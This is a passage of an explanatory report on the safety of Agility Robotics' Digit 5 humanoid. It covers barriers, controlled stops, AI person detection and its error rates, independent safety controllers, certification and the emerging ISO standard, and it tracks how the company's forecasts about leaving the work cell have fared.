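Johnson's limit is probably temporary. GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, which succeeded in only 0.88% of trials under the same test conditions. Robot policies can also improve through practice. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained policies by trial and error across many tasks at once. The policies also got better at tasks they hadn't practised, and the gains were larger when the training tasks were more varied. If this works on a fleet of real robots, companies won't have to retrain them separately for every job.

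People building robots still expect it to take years. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, recently estimated that robots would be part of daily life in 5 to 10 years. Three years earlier, he would have said probably not in his lifetime. Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese humanoid maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that the industry's "ChatGPT moment" was 2 to 10 years away and that his robots still needed retraining for each new task. He had been more optimistic a year earlier, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

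Wang's milestone is a robot that can enter an unfamiliar place and handle about 80% of tasks from spoken or written commands. Such a robot would be very useful but could still fail about one task in five, so reaching the milestone wouldn't settle whether AI should fully control a heavy machine.

Johnson doesn't say in these interviews what error rate would be low enough. That depends on the robot's surroundings. In the invented example, removing the fence makes it a hundred times more likely that a person is in reach, so the AI's error rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 to keep the number of injuries the same.

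## What protects people when the robot's AI is wrong?

For now, the main protection is a barrier between people and the robots. The Digits now in use also have an emergency stop and a separate safety controller, but Agility doesn't consider these enough to let people walk among the robots. Digit 5 is supposed to work without the barrier by detecting people and reacting to them. AI does part of the detecting, so an AI error could remove that protection.

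### The work cell and the "big unlock"

A work cell protects people with a barrier, so the robot doesn't have to recognise them. Anyone outside the barrier is out of reach, even if Digit's software picks the wrong shelf or swings an arm the wrong way. Johnson told McKinsey that the barriers are about waist high and compared them to the lines that factories already draw around machinery that might swing unexpectedly.

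Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, a company account from mid-2026, says the third generation of its Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new danger. They later moved the controller on board, made the stop gentler and gave customers' staff a control pendant. The company judged that these changes still couldn't guarantee people's safety, and it put every deployed robot behind barriers.

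The barriers limit what Digit can do. Customers have told Johnson they would like to send a robot to the loading dock to fetch a box, according to ITPro, but a robot can't do that from inside a pen. She called leaving the work cell "the big unlock" for humanoids. She also told Nikkei Asia that the real market lies outside it, according to OODA Loop. She is probably right about the economics. A fixed robot arm or a conveyor can often do a job that stays in one small area, so legs are most useful when the robot can travel.

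### Why Digit can't just switch off

Cutting the power makes many industrial machines safer. A robot arm bolted to the floor, for example, can lock its brakes and stay where it is. But Digit stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so cutting the power at the wrong moment would drop a heavy machine on whatever is beside it.

Digit therefore has a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and settles, and the power goes off only afterwards. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes this as stopping gently without falling over. But the stop takes time and relies on the balance software. If that software has failed, a controlled stop may not be possible.

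Claims Journal says legged humanoids are less predictable than similar machines on wheels and pose a bigger safety risk near people. A four-wheeled cart stays upright without power, but a legged robot falls, as does one that balances on two wheels, like a Segway. A legged robot can also trip or slip, and if someone bumps it, it may take a sudden step to recover, perhaps towards that person.

### How Digit 5 should react to a person

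Agility defines cooperative safety as working in the same space as people, "at a safe distance", without barriers. It doesn't mean Digit can safely bump into someone or hand them a box.

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) announced the new robot on 15 September. Its intended behaviour has four steps:

1. Cameras and other sensors watch the surroundings continuously.
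2. AI algorithms decide whether something nearby is a person. Johnson's example is a robot in an aisle that has to recognise "a human, not a stone pillar".
3. Digit chooses a response. It can steer around the person, stop or sit down.
4. Lights and sounds warn people when Digit is about to move.

Agility's technology chief, Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the robot can take different precautions "depending on exactly what sort of human presence is detected". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. This is sensible for a balancing robot, though the headline makes it sound like cowering. A robot that is already low has less far to fall and can probably cut power to its legs more safely.

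If Digit mistakes a person for a pillar, it may pass too close. The opposite mistake will make it keep stopping unnecessarily, and a customer may be tempted to turn the sensitivity down. NVIDIA describes this problem of false alarms in autonomous forklifts, which can slow to a crawl inside a trailer because their sensors mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles.

Digit also has to detect people early enough. A simple estimate of the distance it needs is:

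distance needed = person's speed × (detection time + stopping time) + distance Digit travels before stopping

Suppose a person walks towards Digit at 1.6 metres per second while Digit approaches at 1 metre per second, and Digit takes 0.3 seconds to detect the person and another second to stop. These figures are invented. The person covers about 2.1 metres before Digit stops, and Digit covers about 0.8 metres if it slows steadily, so they need to start at least 2.9 metres apart to avoid touching. Digit 5 is nearly six feet tall, so keeping the person clear if it falls would take roughly another 1.8 metres.

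That is easy in an open hall but hard at a blind corner, where a person may first come into view two metres away. Digit could walk slowly near corners, though it would get less done. A customer could also put cameras in places the robot can't see.

### The safety controller, NVIDIA's chip and FORT's stop button

Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, describes three layers of protection: AI that spots people and triggers a response, warning lights and sounds, and an independent safety controller. Current Digits already have such a controller, a small industrial computer that is separate from the main software and can step in when that software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

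The controller is valuable because it is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. It checks a few conditions, such as whether someone has pressed the emergency stop, and halts the robot when one of them is met. It doesn't need information about which bin Digit has chosen or why.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* says that the controller on the current Digit provides safety functions at performance level d, the second-highest of five grades in the machinery standard ISO 13849. This grade corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. It is good evidence that the stop will work when something triggers it, but it does not measure whether an AI system will notice a person and trigger the stop.

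For Digit 5, Agility is using an onboard NVIDIA computer, IGX Thor, to detect people. Its chip has powerful AI processors and a "safety island", a small section with its own power, clock and connections. If the AI side crashes, the island should keep working. NVIDIA also supplies Halos OS, safety software that runs on the chip and collects reports of hardware errors. Agility still has to supply the system that recognises people and decides how Digit should respond to them.

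FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls for machines, adds protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT's partnership with Agility Robotics includes a hand-held pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once, and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. FORT already sells a wearable wireless stop, described in FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro*, though the Digit pendant may be a different product.

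The pendant would help when a robot wanders into the wrong aisle or repeats a mistake. It is much less useful against a sudden arm movement or a fall, because a person has to see the problem and press the button first. One manager with a pendant also can't watch a whole fleet.

Sensors outside the robot could help more, especially at blind corners. NVIDIA has published a design in which cameras around a building track people and vehicles and send safety signals to the robots. If the software detects dim lighting, a blocked camera or a lost connection, the system relies on the robot's own protections instead of the outside cameras.

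NVIDIA's design can also relax protection. In its forklift example, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety sensors when the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. This prevents needless stops, but makes it much more dangerous if the cameras miss someone. There is no sign that Agility plans to mute Digit's sensors this way, and the company would be wise to use external cameras only to add caution until it has a long record of their errors.

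### Is this consistent with Johnson's caution about AI?

Johnson says that a heavy robot mustn't act on an AI's wrong answer. But Digit 5 will keep walking if the AI's answer is that nobody is in the aisle, and the AI can get that wrong too.

Johnson's position is consistent because she objects only to giving AI full control. Detecting people, like keeping balance, is a narrow job that engineers can test heavily. They can also design the system so that the AI's output can only make Digit more careful. A false alarm then wastes some time, and the safety controller and emergency stop keep working regardless of the AI's output.

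A barrier works without detecting people, but Digit 5 replaces it with a detection system that could miss someone. The controller can't make up for a missed detection unless it has another source of information about where people are. If the detection system and the planner share a camera, a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once. Separate sensors of different types would reduce that risk.

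Small error rates also matter more in a large fleet. Suppose a warehouse has 150 Digits and each meets a person 200 times a day, which makes 30,000 encounters. A system that detects people 99.9% of the time would miss 30 a day. One that missed only 1 in 100,000 would still miss someone about every three days. Most misses would injure nobody, because the person would be out of the way or would step aside, but the example shows why an impressive demonstration is weak evidence of safety. Agility has not given a miss rate in its public accounts of Digit 5.

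Google, whose Gemini model interpreted Johnson's commands in Barcelona, says its robot models can detect people but are not a guaranteed, safety-rated system for doing so. A safety rating requires evidence about how often a system fails dangerously and what happens when it does. A general model may be very good at spotting people and still lack that evidence. Agility seems to accept this distinction, since it is building a dedicated detection system on safety hardware rather than relying on whichever language model plans Digit's work.

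### Who checks the system?

Agility says it will measure how well its AI models perform, identify what makes them fail and manage the remaining risk. It also plans to monitor the robots after delivery, in case a model gets worse over time or meets conditions that nobody anticipated. These are good principles that respond directly to Johnson's worry about unexplained errors, but they are commitments rather than results.

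Operating experience alone can't show whether the AI is safe enough. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours, a company would need about three million hours without such a failure. Digit has reportedly operated for 65,000 hours, all with earlier versions. With ordinary safety hardware, engineers can avoid this problem by studying how each component fails and adding backups. This is harder with a neural network because nobody can list everything that might make it overlook a person.

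Outside inspection should help. According to NVIDIA, Agility is using the chipmaker's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against several standards. An outside agency would then do the final certification. The lab is accredited, but NVIDIA also sells the chip and backs Agility, so the agency's verdict deserves more trust. The chip needs checking too, and in June 2026, Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that the testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and Halos OS for certification readiness.

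Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that Digit had passed a safety field inspection recognised by OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. The company unveiled Digit 5 ten months later, so the inspection isn't evidence that the new robot can detect people reliably.

There is also no finished international standard for this kind of machine. According to the proposal for one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that actively balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that balance on legs, wheels or anything else.

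Work on the standard began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, so experts could still change the requirements, and further rounds of voting lay ahead. Agility proposed the standard and is helping to write it. The company knows more than most about how these robots fail, but it has an interest in rules that Digit can meet.

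Digit 5 may still be certified before the standard is finished, because an agency can assess it against general standards for safety systems. A customer would then have to check what the certificate covers, because a certificate for the emergency stop or the computer chip wouldn't show that the whole robot is safe beside people. Johnson seems to agree, saying in Manufacturing Digital's *NVIDIA & Agility* that safety has to be "validated across the entire system".

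### Johnson's forecasts about leaving the work cell

In Barcelona in March 2025, Johnson said that Agility "has solved for" working outside the cell and would demonstrate it later that year. She also said that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area. Agility sounded more cautious the same month at ProMat, a logistics trade show. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) quotes Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, on a path for Digit and people to "one day work side by side".

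The promised demonstration probably didn't take place in 2025, at least in public. In November, Johnson said that Agility had "the first prototype together in our labs", according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Torres's *What's New at Agility Robotics, According to Its CTO* reports that, around the time of a deal Agility announced in December, Velagapudi said people should start seeing "sneak peeks" of the new robot over the next twelve months. Agility probably wouldn't have promised sneak peeks of a robot it had already shown. It may have given customers a private demonstration, but the earliest clear public showing seems to be the video from September 2026.

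| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Digit able to work near people within about 18 months | Still behind barriers in early 2026 |
| March 2025 | Demonstration outside the work cell that year | No known public demonstration in 2025 |
| November 2025 | Full commercial availability in early 2027 | Wider availability now planned for late 2027 |
| August 2026 | First Digit 5 units with customers in December 2026 | Early access now planned for around mid-2027 |

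The August date comes from eWeek's report of the company's schedule, not from Johnson. By the unveiling a month later, the planned date had moved about six months further out, although "early access" may not mean quite the same thing as the first units reaching customers. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described Digit 5 as in development.

When Johnson said "solved", she may have meant that Agility had a workable design, which would be consistent with it having a prototype eight months later. But a customer needs a tested and certified product before taking down a fence, and on the current schedule even early access will begin more than two years after she said it.
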